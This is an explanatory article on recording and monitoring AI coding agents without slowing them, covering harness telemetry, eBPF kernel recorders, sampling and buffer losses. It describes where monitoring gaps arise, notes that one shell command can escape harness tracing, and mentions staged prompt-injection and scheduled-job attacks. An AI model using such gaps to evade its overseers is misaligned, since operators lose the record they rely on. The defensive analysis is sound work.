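# Monitoring AI agents without slowing them, and the gaps this leaves

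## How an agent's actions are watched and recorded

An AI agent consists of a language model, which acts through software tools in a loop, and the program that runs it. Companies use agents to write code and maintain servers on real machines, where a mistake or a malicious instruction can delete files or leak data. The people responsible for those machines want to know what an agent did, and often they want a person or a second program to judge its actions. A monitor is any component that records or judges these actions, and a monitor that only records them is called a recorder. Many monitors must not slow or break the agent, and as a result some actions are never recorded.

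A language model only produces text, and the program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompt, sends it to the model and reads the reply. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the reply is either a final answer to the user or a request for a tool call, according to Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The request is a structured message that names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell tool and the command `ls`. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies without requesting a tool. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

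The word "harness" was used earlier in software testing for the scripts that run a program against set tasks and collect the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) uses timing to distinguish an agent harness, which works during the task, from a test harness, which grades from outside. The paper requires an agent harness to have a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that works even if the model does not follow instructions. Every tool call passes through the agent harness, so it is the obvious first place to put a monitor.

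### A failing test

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a run in which a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. In the first turn, the model requests the shell tool with the command `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The harness executes the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. In the second turn, the model requests the source file and the test file. In the third, it requests an edit to the source file and another test run, which passes. The fourth reply contains only a sentence announcing the fix and no tool call, so the loop ends.

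For the harness, the first of those turns consists of one command and one block of returned text, but much more happens on the machine. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts npm, and npm starts the test runner, which may start several worker processes. Each of these processes, or running programs, has a parent that started it, so together they form a tree with the harness at its root. The runner might also write a cache and some temporary files, and the test script might first open a network connection to download a missing package. None of these steps requires another reply from the model, and none has to appear in the text returned to it.

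An ordinary program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start a process, open a file or reach the network. It makes each request through a system call, which the Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". The run above would include `clone`, which creates a process, `execve`, which runs a program in it, `openat`, which opens a file, and `connect`, which opens a network connection. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded 521 events from one chain of actions, in which an agent was asked to download and build a C project and followed a malicious instruction hidden on a web page along the way.

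### Four places to observe

A recorder inside the harness captures the prompts, replies and tool calls that the harness handles, but not what the processes started by a command go on to do. Setting one up requires instrumentation, which OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes as code that emits logs, traces and measurements from the system's own components. OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises such data. A log holds detailed, timed records of single events. A trace, as freeCodeCamp defines it, is the path of one request through a system, split by time into nested requests. In Claude Code, the trace for the failing test would begin with an entry, called a span, for the developer's prompt, with a span nested under it for each model request and tool call. Anthropic notes that these spans leave out the text of prompts and the details of tool inputs by default, so the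 trace would show that the shell tool ran and for how long, but not that the command was `npm test`. An operator can choose to include this content, but the processes that the command starts still do not inherit the settings that tell Claude Code where to send its telemetry. A program among them appears in the trace only if its developers built in telemetry and someone configured it. Zheng and colleagues say that a single shell command is therefore enough to escape this kind of monitoring.

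A gateway is a separate program that stands between the agent and its tools. It can record every request and response that passes through it, but not calls to tools that the harness runs itself. Agents often reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tool servers, and a gateway can sit on that connection. In Codex, Bolin explains, the shell tool starts processes locally, while MCP servers provide additional tools such as a weather forecast. A gateway in front of those servers would record a request for the weather but not a test run in the shell, unless the operator also moved the shell behind the gateway.

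Monitoring from the kernel can show the processes, files and connections on a machine whichever program is behind them, but it doesn't show why the agent used them. In a record of system calls alone, a process writing a data-analysis script looks much like one writing a malicious script. On Linux, kernel monitoring usually relies on eBPF, a facility for loading small programs into the kernel. According to the *eBPF Documentation*, these programs run when the kernel or an application passes a hook point, such as the start of a system call. Because code inside the kernel could crash the whole machine, a verifier checks each program before it may run. The CNCF, the foundation behind much open-source infrastructure software, says the verifier checks for faults including infinite loops, out-of-bounds memory access and unauthorised kernel functions. The safeguards also keep the programs small,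 with only 512 bytes of working stack. An eBPF program can record and report that a process called `connect`, but any lengthy analysis has to happen elsewhere.

The last position is the end state. An observer there compares what existed before the run with what exists after it. This shows what the agent left behind, but not what disappeared or took effect on another machine. In the failing test example, the observer sees the edited source file, the passing tests and perhaps the downloaded package. The temporary files are gone, and the network connection left no trace in the code. Claude Code saves snapshots of files before it edits them, which makes part of this comparison easy, but Anthropic warns that the snapshots cannot cover actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. Much human review of coding agents still happens at this point. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*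 (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who has passing tests and a compact diff (the list of changed lines), but cannot tell from them whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour or which of the agent's decisions carried the most risk.

Recent tools try to collect and match an agent's requests, which are visible in the harness, and their effects, which are visible in the kernel. AgentSight does this without modifying the harness. It attaches eBPF programs to the agent's encryption library to read traffic with the model before encryption and after decryption, and it traces system calls at the same time. It uses three signals to link a system call to a model reply: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the call came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and whether the call and the reply share a file name, an address or a command.

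Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, object that this is inference after the fact, and that it fails when an agent schedules a job that an unrelated system process runs an hour later. Their recorder assigns a number in the kernel to each independent prompt to the model. A process that handles the exchange carries that number and passes it to its child processes and to any file it writes, and the next process to open the file picks it up. For the failing test, the record of the network connection would already contain the number of the prompt that led to the connection.

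### The path of a record

When the test script's process calls `connect` to open a connection, the kernel reaches the capture point, a hook where AgentLoupe has attached an eBPF program. The program looks up the number that the process carries, attaches it to the connection and writes a short record into a buffer, a stretch of memory that holds data until another component reads it. The kernel can then carry on without waiting for the reader. The buffer's size is fixed, however, so records can be lost if the reader falls too far behind. AgentLoupe has two buffers, one of 64 MiB for the text of the model traffic and another for process, file and connection events.

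Outside the kernel, a collector empties both buffers and merges their contents into a single stream. The model traffic arrives in fragments, often compressed, and a decoder restores it to whole requests and responses. Another component then groups all records by their number and writes them to a database. A human reviewer can browse the result as a timeline or as a process tree. AgentLoupe also passes each group to a second language model, which returns findings, each with a threat level, a confidence level and the supporting events.

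Bao and colleagues staged an attack in which the agent installed a scheduled job that later opened a connection to the attacker. The recorder collected 165 raw entries over five exchanges with the model, and the reviewing model reported the attack with a confidence of 0.95. Their evaluation includes only one other such case. The two cases show that the path works from end to end, but they are little evidence of its reliability, because Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the numbers are attached to the wrong process or how often the reviewing model errs.

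A record from the harness travels a similar route. When `npm test` returns, Claude Code closes the span for that tool call and adds it to a batch in memory. Every five seconds, by default, it sends the batch to a collector, here a server that may receive data from many agents. The collector forwards the data to a storage system where reviewers can search it. A span that just misses one batch therefore stays on the agent's machine for almost five seconds. Anthropic states that if something kills the process during that time, the contents of the batch are lost. If the collector is unreachable, the agent keeps working normally and Claude Code discards the data, by default without reporting an error to the application. Claude Code also writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the same machine, so a local copy may remain if the exported one is lost.

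### Before the action or after it

Everything on this path happens while the agent continues. By the time a reviewer reads about the connection, the package has long since arrived. This monitoring is asynchronous because the agent doesn't wait for the monitor to check an action before taking it, as it would in synchronous monitoring.

Claude Code offers both through hooks, which are commands or other checks that an operator attaches to points in the loop. With a synchronous hook before each tool call, the harness would pass the text `npm test` to the monitor and start nothing until the monitor returned a decision. If the monitor blocked the call, there would be no shell, test runner or connection, and the model would receive the reason for the block instead of the test output. With an asynchronous hook, the harness starts the hook and moves on immediately. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* says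 that such a hook cannot block anything, because the action it would have controlled has already completed.

How long the agent waits depends on the check. A script that searches a command for `rm -rf`, which deletes whole directories, needs almost no time. A hook that queries a language model has a default limit of 30 seconds, and one that starts a second agent to investigate has a limit of 60 seconds. In a coding task with dozens of tool calls, such delays would add up. A synchronous monitor also has less information because it must decide before the action runs. It can check the command `npm test`, for example, but not the connection that the script will later open. Only a monitor that runs after the action can judge what the command did.

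Asynchronous recording also slows the agent slightly, because the eBPF program runs briefly as part of the system call. Bao and colleagues found that three coding tasks took between 4.5 and 8.0 percent longer with AgentLoupe running. They averaged five runs per task, and one task ran 0.1 percent faster with a reduced version of the tool than with no tool, so small differences in these figures mean little.

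In the example, the connection may be missing from the record because its event was dropped from a full buffer, or because it took a route that had no capture point. A gap is any action missing from the record, whatever the cause. How do gaps arise in deployed systems? Can an agent cause one, by accident or on purpose? If the monitor is not allowed to make the agent wait, what can an operator still guarantee about how complete the record is?

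## What a monitor that must not slow the system is forbidden to do

A monitor can harm the system it watches without delaying it, for example by using up memory the agent needs or crashing the machine they share. Non-interference is the requirement that a monitor not delay, starve, crash or alter the system it watches. A monitor can obey some of these four prohibitions while violating others.

### Four prohibitions

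A monitor that must not slow the system may not make the agent wait. The agent can spend a short, bounded time running the monitor's code, but it must never pause until another component replies, finishes its work or frees some space. In Claude Code, asynchronous hooks follow this rule, but synchronous hooks don't. A stricter rule that allowed no delay at all would exclude every monitor that runs code on the agent's path.

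A monitor must not take resources that the agent needs. Even a recorder that works in the background can slow the agent by occupying a processor core or filling the memory. Every recorder uses some processor time and memory, so the operator has to set a limit and measure use against it. An OpenTelemetry benchmark measures processor use at 10,000 spans per second by default. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a Google tracing system whose collecting program ran at the lowest priority on each machine, so that other programs went first when processor time was short. Even in an unrealistically heavy load test, the collecting program never used more than 0.3 percent of one core.

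A monitor's failures must not disrupt the agent. If the monitor crashes or can't reach its server, the agent should keep running as if no monitor were installed. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* applies this rule to span processors, small pieces of code that run whenever a span starts or ends. They run on the application's own thread, so they should not block it or throw exceptions, which are errors that can abort the program.

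Finally, a monitor must not change what the system does. Sigelman and colleagues had Dapper write trace data to local files and collect it separately, rather than send it back inside the replies that Google's servers exchange. Those replies were often smaller than ten kilobytes, while a trace could contain thousands of spans, so the trace data would have been much larger than the application's own data and would have altered the network traffic that engineers wanted to study. For an agent, blocking a tool call most clearly breaks this rule, because the model's next request depends on what the last one returned.

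### Block or lose data

OpenTelemetry's performance specification lists two of these prohibitions as its key principles: a library "should not block end user application by default", and it should not consume unbounded memory. These principles conflict when an application produces data faster than the library can send it. Once unsent data fills the memory set aside for it, the library must either block the application or discard some data.

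Under the specification, developers should let the operator choose between preventing information loss and preventing blocking. If the operator chooses to prevent loss, the library keeps everything and may consume a lot of resources. Otherwise, it drops some information under overwhelming load and writes a warning when the loss starts and another when it ends. The operator should be able to change the threshold for dropping. OpenTelemetry also recommends a metric for the effective sampling ratio, the share of data that gets through. As an exception, the library may block the application at shutdown while it sends the remaining data, preferably with a time limit that the operator can set.

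By default under the *Tracing SDK* specification, finished spans enter a queue that holds 2,048, and the processor drops spans when the queue is full. It sends a batch every five seconds, the same interval as in Claude Code, or sooner if 512 spans are waiting. Only one export runs at a time, and the processor cancels any export that takes longer than 30 seconds. If the collector hangs, an application that finishes more than about 68 spans a second will therefore fill an empty queue before the first timeout. One agent is unlikely to work that fast, but a service that runs hundreds of agents in one process might.

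If an export fails, the processor must drop that batch, and any retrying is up to the exporter. A span that arrives can also be incomplete, because by default the library may discard a span's events after the 128th. Operators can sometimes make the application wait when the queue is full. The Go version of the library, in OpenTelemetry's *batch_span_processor.go*, has the same default queue but offers a setting for this called `BlockOnQueueFull`.

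OpenTelemetry wrote these rules for ordinary applications and is now extending its standards to agents. In 2026 CNCF published similar advice for agent traces, saying that tool execution should never wait for a tracing server to accept data and that if the server is unreachable, "you lose telemetry — not availability". In the same advice, CNCF calls for an append-only audit record of every tool call, so that an operator can reconstruct what happened. It leaves open whether, when that record is unavailable, a tool call should wait until the storage works again or go ahead unrecorded.

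### The CrowdStrike outage

Operators have good reason to worry about monitors. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security monitor, disabled millions of the computers it was protecting. Part of the sensor ran as a driver inside the Windows kernel.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file of detection rules. The company regularly sent such files to its sensors so they could recognise new attacks without new code. CrowdStrike had defined one type of rule with 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for several months, because the existing rules accepted any value in the 21st field and so the sensor never read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value there. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of its list into invalid memory, and Windows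 crashed.

The day after the outage, Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices ran critical services. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went offline, air travel was disrupted and hospitals had to cancel appointments. About 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were not back online until 29 July.

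The same mistake in an ordinary application would have crashed only that application. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), code in the kernel "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". Security companies accept the risk because a kernel driver can see activity across the whole system and load before malicious software does. It is also harder to disable, even for an attacker with administrator rights, and may handle large volumes of data faster. CrowdStrike says its driver can also stop a malicious process or keep a malicious file from reaching the disk.

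Microsoft's certification programme tests each new release of the sensor with the rule files that exist at the time, but CrowdStrike sends out more rule files afterwards, so testing the driver did not remove the risk. Since the outage, CrowdStrike has added the missing check on the length of the list. It now releases rule files in stages and lets customers decide when to install them.

In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft announced a private preview of a platform that lets security products run outside the kernel, like any other application. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Security products can use it to monitor and block activity involving files, processes and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Windows also has a way to recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble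 during startup.

Few products use the platform so far. Microsoft lists one each from Bitdefender and Sophos for the end of 2026, and Falcon for the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike says it will "augment" Falcon's protection in the kernel, so the driver will apparently stay. The change makes a monitor's failure less likely to crash the machine, much as the eBPF verifier does on Linux. But it doesn't remove delay, because a file operation that needs a verdict from a security product has to wait for it wherever the product runs.

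### Three hard cases

A kernel probe runs inline, so the system call pauses until the probe finishes. Whether this counts as interference depends on what the probe does in that time. Windows has a comparable mechanism in driver callbacks, which run when a process or thread starts or exits. Microsoft's *Understanding the rationale behind a rule when trying to circumvent it* (2026) covers the rules for these callbacks. They should be short and should not call other processes or synchronise with other threads. Slow work should go in a queue for a background thread.

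Microsoft's support engineers often trace a frozen system to a driver that queued its work, as the rules advise, and then waited for it to finish. The documentation has explicitly forbidden such waiting since 2020. A probe can run without interfering with the system if its running time depends only on its own few instructions. Even a very short probe becomes a synchronous monitor once it waits for another component.

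Even brief probes can add up. In Dapper, Google's tracing system, creating and closing a span took about 200 nanoseconds, but tracing every request in a web search cluster raised the average response time by 16.3 percent, partly because the system also had to write the spans to disk. Tracing one request in 16 raised it by 2.1 percent, which was within the experimental error of 2.5 percent. An operator should therefore set the overhead limit for a whole task rather than a single event. Bao and colleagues measured AgentLoupe's overhead over whole coding tasks.

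A monitor that reads a copy of the agent's traffic comes closest to obeying all four prohibitions. For example, a network switch can send the copy to a second machine, where the monitor runs. The agent does not wait for the monitor or share a processor with it, and the agent's traffic still gets through if the monitor crashes. A monitor that runs on the agent's own machine does compete with the agent for resources, which is why Dapper's collector had such a low priority.

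Under this arrangement, the reader can fall behind. Half of Dapper's trace data reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest two percent could take many hours.

A model that classifies tool calls as acceptable or suspicious breaks the rule against slowing the system if it holds each call for a second. Over 200 calls, that adds more than three minutes, even though the agent's own model often takes longer than a second to reply. The agent also depends on the classifier. If the classifier's server fails, the harness must either stop the agent or let calls through unchecked. And whenever the classifier rejects a call, it changes what the agent does next.

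An operator may decide that the check is worth the interference, but shouldn't describe the monitor as non-interfering. The same classifier could instead run on separate hardware and read a copy of each call while the tool runs. It would then comply with all four prohibitions, but its verdict would arrive after the command had started.

### Sampling

A monitor can reduce its overhead by sampling, which means recording only some of the events. The operator chooses in advance how large a gap this leaves, but not how many more spans a full queue will drop.

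Sigelman and colleagues designed Dapper, Google's tracing tool, to sample requests because teams would have been reluctant to install a tool that noticeably slowed their services. The first production version traced on average one request in 1,024. They argued that this was enough for busy services because a pattern worth noticing would turn up thousands of times. At that rate, the chance of missing a pattern that occurs in 5,000 requests is (1023/1024)^5000, or about 0.8 percent. For a pattern that occurs in only one request, the chance is 99.9 percent. Sampling can therefore catch slow responses, which tend to recur, but is likely to miss an agent deleting a production database, which may happen only once.

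Google's engineers ran into a milder form of this problem, because services with little traffic could miss important events at the standard sampling rate, although they could easily have handled a higher one. Google therefore began to set a target number of traces per unit of time, so that a quiet service would record a larger share of its requests. Dapper stored the sampling probability with each trace, so analysts could estimate how many times an event had happened in total. A service with only dozens of requests a second could trace them all. Most single agents make far fewer tool calls than that, so the overhead of recording is a weak reason to sample tool calls. It is a better reason to sample kernel events, which are much more numerous, and the work of reviewing the records can be a reason to sample either.

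What the operator samples also matters. Suppose an agent's session contains k events, any one of which would alert a reviewer, and the monitor records each event independently with probability p. The monitor misses each of these events with probability 1 − p, so it misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 percent and k is 5, that is 0.99^5, or about 95 percent.

Dapper, however, kept or discarded whole traces. Its collector turned each trace's identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and kept the trace if the number was below a set value. All spans of a trace share the identifier, so they stay together. If an operator samples whole agent sessions this way at 1 percent, the chance of missing every telling event in a session is 1 − p, or 99 percent, however many there are.

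| Telling events in one session | All missed, events sampled independently at 1% | All missed, whole sessions sampled at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 95% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 300 | 5% | 99% |

On these figures, sampling events looks better, but it shows a reviewer less of each session it catches. When it catches a session with five telling events, 98 percent of the time it records only one of them, with little of what came before or after. Sampling whole sessions catches fewer of them but records each one in full. On average, both methods record the same number of telling events. At a 1 percent sampling rate, neither is adequate if a single session can do serious harm. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the five events, an operator would have to record about 45 percent of all events, or 95 percent of all sessions.

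A monitor can sample some kinds of activity more heavily than others. One example configuration in the *Tracing SDK* specification records all of a shop's checkout requests, no routine health checks and 10 percent of other requests. An operator of agents could likewise record every session with access to production servers. In the specification's example, though, the sampler makes its decision at the first span, and later spans follow it. Such a rule can use what is known at the start of a session, such as the user or the available tools, but not what the agent does later.

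Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, suggest statistically sampling agent traces and monitoring more closely when an anomaly appears. This could help when an agent's behaviour deteriorates gradually, but it would do little about a harmful action that looks ordinary or ends before the closer monitoring begins.

### Detection without prevention

A monitor that never holds an action can detect and record it but cannot prevent it. For example, Windows reports a handful of sensitive system calls to security products in near real time, but Uhlmann and Bousseaden, writing for the security company Elastic, say they would strongly prefer inline callbacks that can block malicious activity. An asynchronous monitor can still have the harness end the session, which prevents whatever the agent would have done next. That is valuable if an attack takes many steps, but it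 cannot undo a step the agent has already taken, such as sending a customer database to an outside server.

CNCF treats alerts as a second line of defence because an agent stuck in a tight loop can use up its budget in seconds, before an alert goes out. The first line is a set of checks that run before each call: a cap on iterations, a budget of calls for each tool, and a rule that blocks identical consecutive calls. Comparing a counter with a limit takes almost no time, so these checks add no more delay than a brief kernel probe. But they change what the agent does, because the harness refuses calls it would otherwise have carried out. An operator who wants the monitor to prevent even one action has to allow at least that much interference. If a model has to judge whether a call is harmful, the operator has to accept the delay as well.

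## Events dropped under load

When a recorder's buffer is full, the recorder has to either make the agent wait or drop events. How soon the buffer fills, and how many events the recorder then loses, depend on how fast events arrive and how fast another program, the reader, removes them.

### Why a full buffer forces a choice

Suppose A events enter a buffer every second and the reader removes D of them, with A larger than D. The backlog grows by A − D events a second, so an empty buffer with room for B events fills up after B/(A − D) seconds. The recorder can then make the processes that produce the events wait for space, which brings A down to D. If it must not slow them down, it has to discard A − D events a second, or a fraction 1 − D/A of those that arrive. Moving the overflow to disk doesn't avoid this choice, because a disk is only a larger and slower buffer.

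For example, if 200,000 events arrive every second, the reader removes 150,000, and the buffer has room for one million, then the backlog grows by 50,000 a second and fills the buffer in 20 seconds. After that, the recorder loses a quarter of new events. It loses 2 million of the 12 million events in the first minute, or about 17 percent, and nearly 25 percent over an hour. A recorder that made the processes wait instead would lose nothing, but the same minute of work would take about 73 seconds.

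If the burst lasts only 15 seconds, 750,000 events pile up and the recorder loses none. The reader catches up once the rate falls below 150,000 events per second. A recorder can therefore keep every event in a short test and still lose a quarter of them in a long software build.

The recorder also needs a rule for which events to drop. If it refuses new arrivals, as OpenTelemetry's span queue does, it keeps the start of the overload but loses some of what follows. Overwriting the oldest records instead preserves the most recent activity at the expense of the beginning, which may be the part an investigator most needs. Both rules lose the same number of events, and neither depends on what the events contain.

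### Ways round the limit

An operator can try to avoid the choice by changing A, D or B. Enlarging the buffer, B, is the easiest change but helps the least. With room for two million events, the buffer in the example fills in 40 seconds instead of 20, and the recorder then loses a quarter of the events as before. A larger buffer also means that events can wait longer to be recorded. At 150,000 events a second, an event at the back of a full buffer waits almost seven seconds if the buffer holds one million events, and more than 13 if it holds two million.

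When the reader stops altogether, D is zero and the buffer fills in B/A seconds. The release notes for MySQL Enterprise Monitor 8.0, an older database monitoring tool, give an example. If the tool's collector loses contact with the server, it keeps up to 10 MB of backlog in memory. This buffer fills in 40 minutes with one database or four minutes with ten, and then the collector drops data.

Shorter records help if the reader's speed depends on how many bytes it has to move. In the example, shortening each record by a quarter would raise D from 150,000 to 200,000, just enough to keep up. Shorter records help much less if the reader spends most of its time on work that takes the same time whatever the record's size, such as waking up to fetch it.

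More processing power also raises D, and a second reader might double it if the work divides cleanly. But if the readers run on the agent's own machine, that processor time may be taken from the agent. A machine with more cores can also run more processes at once, so A rises along with D.

Filtering events before they reach the buffer reduces the number that the collector has to process. *Scaling real-time file monitoring with eBPF*, by Ghigoff, Ribas and colleagues, describes how the monitoring company Datadog watches for file tampering. Its machines produce more than 10 billion file events a minute. In early benchmarks, some machines produced events faster than the collector could process them, and the collector lost some of the events. The engineers then moved part of the filtering into the kernel, ahead of the buffer.

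The filter that Ghigoff and colleagues describe uses two lists derived from the detection rules. If a rule concerns only the file `/etc/passwd`, the kernel program receives that name as an "approver" and passes on events that match it. A rule about everything under `/etc/` has no single name to match, so the collector works out at runtime which values can never match a rule, such as files under `/tmp`, and sends them to the kernel as "discarders". Of about 5,000 events a second in the kernel, about 300 reach the collector and fewer than one reaches Datadog's central servers. The kernel removes up to 94 percent of events, and Ghigoff and colleagues report that the collector no longer drops any.

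Filtered events are still missing from the record, although the operator has chosen which ones to leave out through the rules in force at the time. If those rules filtered out events under `/tmp` and investigators learn a month later that an attack used files there, they have no old events to search. Filtering therefore suits a monitor that looks for known patterns better than a recorder meant to show everything an agent did.

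A recorder can also avoid both blocking and dropping events if it can drain them at the maximum rate at which the computer can make system calls. Researchers at Stony Brook University measured how far existing recorders fell short of that rate, then tried to build one that could reach it.

### Losses in existing recorders

In *eAudit* (2024), Sekar, Kimm and Aich began by testing four recorders of system activity: auditd, the standard Linux audit service; sysdig, a widely used monitoring tool; and two research systems, CamFlow and ProvBPF. They configured all four to collect roughly the same information, which for auditd and sysdig meant 80 types of system call. The test machine had a two-core laptop processor, 8 GB of memory and a solid-state drive.

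The researchers ran two programs that make a known number of system calls, so they could count how many were missing from each record. Postmark imitates the file activity of a mail server, and a script called shbm repeatedly starts the tiny program `/bin/echo`. To find out whether speed caused the losses, the researchers inserted pauses into the programs and measured again.

When postmark ran at full speed, CamFlow lost about 66 percent of the events and ProvBPF about 98 percent. The losses shrank as the pauses grew longer. CamFlow's collecting process used a full core and dropped records until the programs were slowed by a factor of 8 to 16. ProvBPF captured a significant share of events only after the programs were slowed by a factor of about 100. Sysdig's record was complete only after they were slowed by a factor of about three.

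Auditd lost nothing, and the researchers did not have to insert any pauses. Instead, it slowed shbm about five times and postmark about eight times, apparently until it could keep up. Auditd had blocked where the other three dropped events. (An administrator can even configure Linux auditing to halt the machine when it cannot record an event.)

Sekar and colleagues also killed each program at a random moment and counted the records still in memory. Those records are lost if the recorder crashes or an intruder with administrator rights kills it.

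| Recorder | Slowdown at which the record was complete | Records still in memory, postmark | Records still in memory, shbm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamFlow | 8 to 16 times | 435,000 | 280,000 |
| sysdig | about 3 times | 52,000 | 70,000 |
| auditd | 5 to 8 times, caused by auditd itself | 79,000 | 88,000 |

CamFlow and ProvBPF needed particular kernel versions, so they ran inside a virtual machine, while auditd and sysdig ran directly on the laptop. This makes the comparison between the two pairs uneven, but the results for sysdig and auditd alone show the choice between dropping and blocking. They also show how much processor time a faster reader can use. Even with pauses long enough to keep its losses under 10 percent, sysdig used 1.3 to 1.7 times as much as the program it was recording.

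The researchers then used a desktop processor with 12 cores and added five programs, including a web server test, a loop that only reads and writes, and a compilation of the Linux kernel. Losses grew when they ran copies on more cores. Sysdig lost most events on many of these workloads and over 95 percent on the worst. On postmark, sysdig lost about 60 percent of events, while two other eBPF tools, Tracee and Tetragon, lost about 90 percent. Sekar and colleagues note that the developers of Tracee and Tetragon may never have meant them to log every system call.

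Most of these programs stress a machine far more than an agent usually does, since an agent spends much of its time waiting for its model. Compiling the kernel is probably the closest to a coding agent's heaviest work. Sysdig lost almost no events there, because a compiler mostly computes and makes relatively few system calls, but Tracee and Tetragon lost a significant share. An operator therefore can't assume that every recorder can keep up with an ordinary build.

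The percentages apply to the versions the researchers tested, on Linux distributions of that time, and newer releases may lose more or less. The block-or-drop argument doesn't depend on the version. An operator can measure a current tool's loss by repeating the experiment, which means running a program with a known number of system calls and counting how many the tool records.

### How eAudit avoids the loss

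eAudit, the recorder that Sekar and colleagues built, also uses eBPF probes but writes much shorter records. One byte identifies the type of event, and a small number takes one byte instead of eight. Each record holds only the last three bytes of the time in nanoseconds, and a separate record supplies the rest whenever it changes, about every 16 milliseconds. In the postmark benchmark, a record averages 17 bytes, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for auditd. To test the effect of record size, the researchers added empty bytes to each record. With 128 bytes added and all 12 cores busy, eAudit began to drop events.

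eAudit shares a 16 MB buffer among all cores, which holds about a million records at 17 bytes each. The read-and-write loop made about 17 million system calls a second, so if the reader stopped, the buffer would fill in roughly 0.06 seconds.

Putting a record into the shared buffer and waking the reader both take time, however short the record is, so eAudit also does both less often. It gives each core its own small cache, which the core can fill without coordinating with the others. When the cache is full, eAudit copies its contents into the shared buffer as a single message, and it wakes the reader only once every few messages.

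Without the caches, eAudit lost up to 60 percent of events on 12 cores. In that test, a program that lists files needed at least 10 events per message to avoid losses, and 18 were enough for all four programs. With the default of 100 events per message, eAudit lost no events, at least on that machine, for any of the seven programs, including the one that made 17 million calls a second.

The programs still took 18 percent longer to run on average, or 5.8 percent longer without the three that the researchers had chosen to push system calls to the limit. Sekar and colleagues also report a figure of 4.5 percent, but that covers only the recorder's processor time on postmark and shbm and leaves out other delays to the program. As in Dapper, short delays add up when a workload has many events.

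The result may also not fully carry over to other setups. In these tests, eAudit wrote its log to a local file, but an operator worried about intruders would send the log over a network to another machine, which might be slower. The researchers expect that machines with many more cores may need several shared buffers or several readers. eAudit also records at most 32 arguments and environment variables when a program starts, so if a build command listed hundreds of files, the log would show the command but omit most of the files.

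### The cost of waiting for a full batch

Collecting events in batches lowers the cost of each event but leaves more of them in memory. Sekar and colleagues describe this trade-off in a model with five quantities:

- N is the number of processor cores.
- p is the number of events in a full cache, which become one message.
- w is the number of messages after which eAudit wakes the reader.
- tq is the time it takes to put one message into the shared buffer and take it out again.
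- ts is the time it takes to wake the reader.

All p events in a message share one tq, and all w × p events between two wake-ups share one ts. The buffering overhead per event is therefore

O = tq/p + ts/(w × p) = (tq + ts/w)/p.

The cost of capturing an event and writing it to the log comes on top of this, but it doesn't depend on the batches. As for memory, each of the N caches can hold up to p events, and up to w messages of p events each can lie in the shared buffer before the reader wakes. The largest number of events in memory is

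L = (N + w)p.

A good setting keeps both O and L low. The researchers give them equal weight and minimise their product:

O × L = (tq + ts/w)(N + w) = N tq + ts + w tq + N ts/w.

The batch size p has cancelled out, so only w affects the product. The derivative with respect to w is tq − N ts/w², which is zero when

w = √(N ts/tq).

On the 12-core machine, tq was measured at 0.772 microseconds and ts at 2.85 microseconds, so the best value of w is √(12 × 2.85/0.772), or about 6.7. On the laptop, which runs four threads at once, both times were much longer, but the best value was about 6.0. Because the product changes little when w is between 5 and 10, eAudit uses 8 on every machine. On the 12-core machine, this makes the product less than one percent higher than the minimum.

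With w at 8 and the default p of 100, O is (0.772 + 2.85/8)/100 microseconds, or about 11 nanoseconds per event, and L is (12 + 8) × 100, or 2,000 events. Other values of p give the following results:

| Events per message (p) | Overhead per event (O) | Most events in memory (L) | O × L, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,128 ns | 20 | 22.6 |
| 18 | 63 ns | 360 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 11 ns | 2,000 | 22.6 |
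| 200 | 5.6 ns | 4,000 | 22.6 |

Doubling p halves the overhead and doubles the number of events at risk. An operator who worries more about losing evidence in a crash than about speed can choose a small p, but only if the reader still keeps up, as the model assumes. In the experiments, the reader fell behind on a busy 12-core machine when p was too far below 18. Unread messages would then pile up until the shared buffer was full, so L would no longer be the maximum.

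The measurements roughly follow the model, more closely on the laptop than on the 12-core machine, where the cores compete for the buffer. In a separate test, eAudit averaged 426 events in memory when programs ran on one core and 1,007 when they ran on 12, both within the limit of 2,000. Sysdig averaged about 35,000 and 188,000. At the rate it was processing events, sysdig needed 35 to 188 milliseconds to clear its backlog, while eAudit needed about one.

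### Priorities and missing numbers

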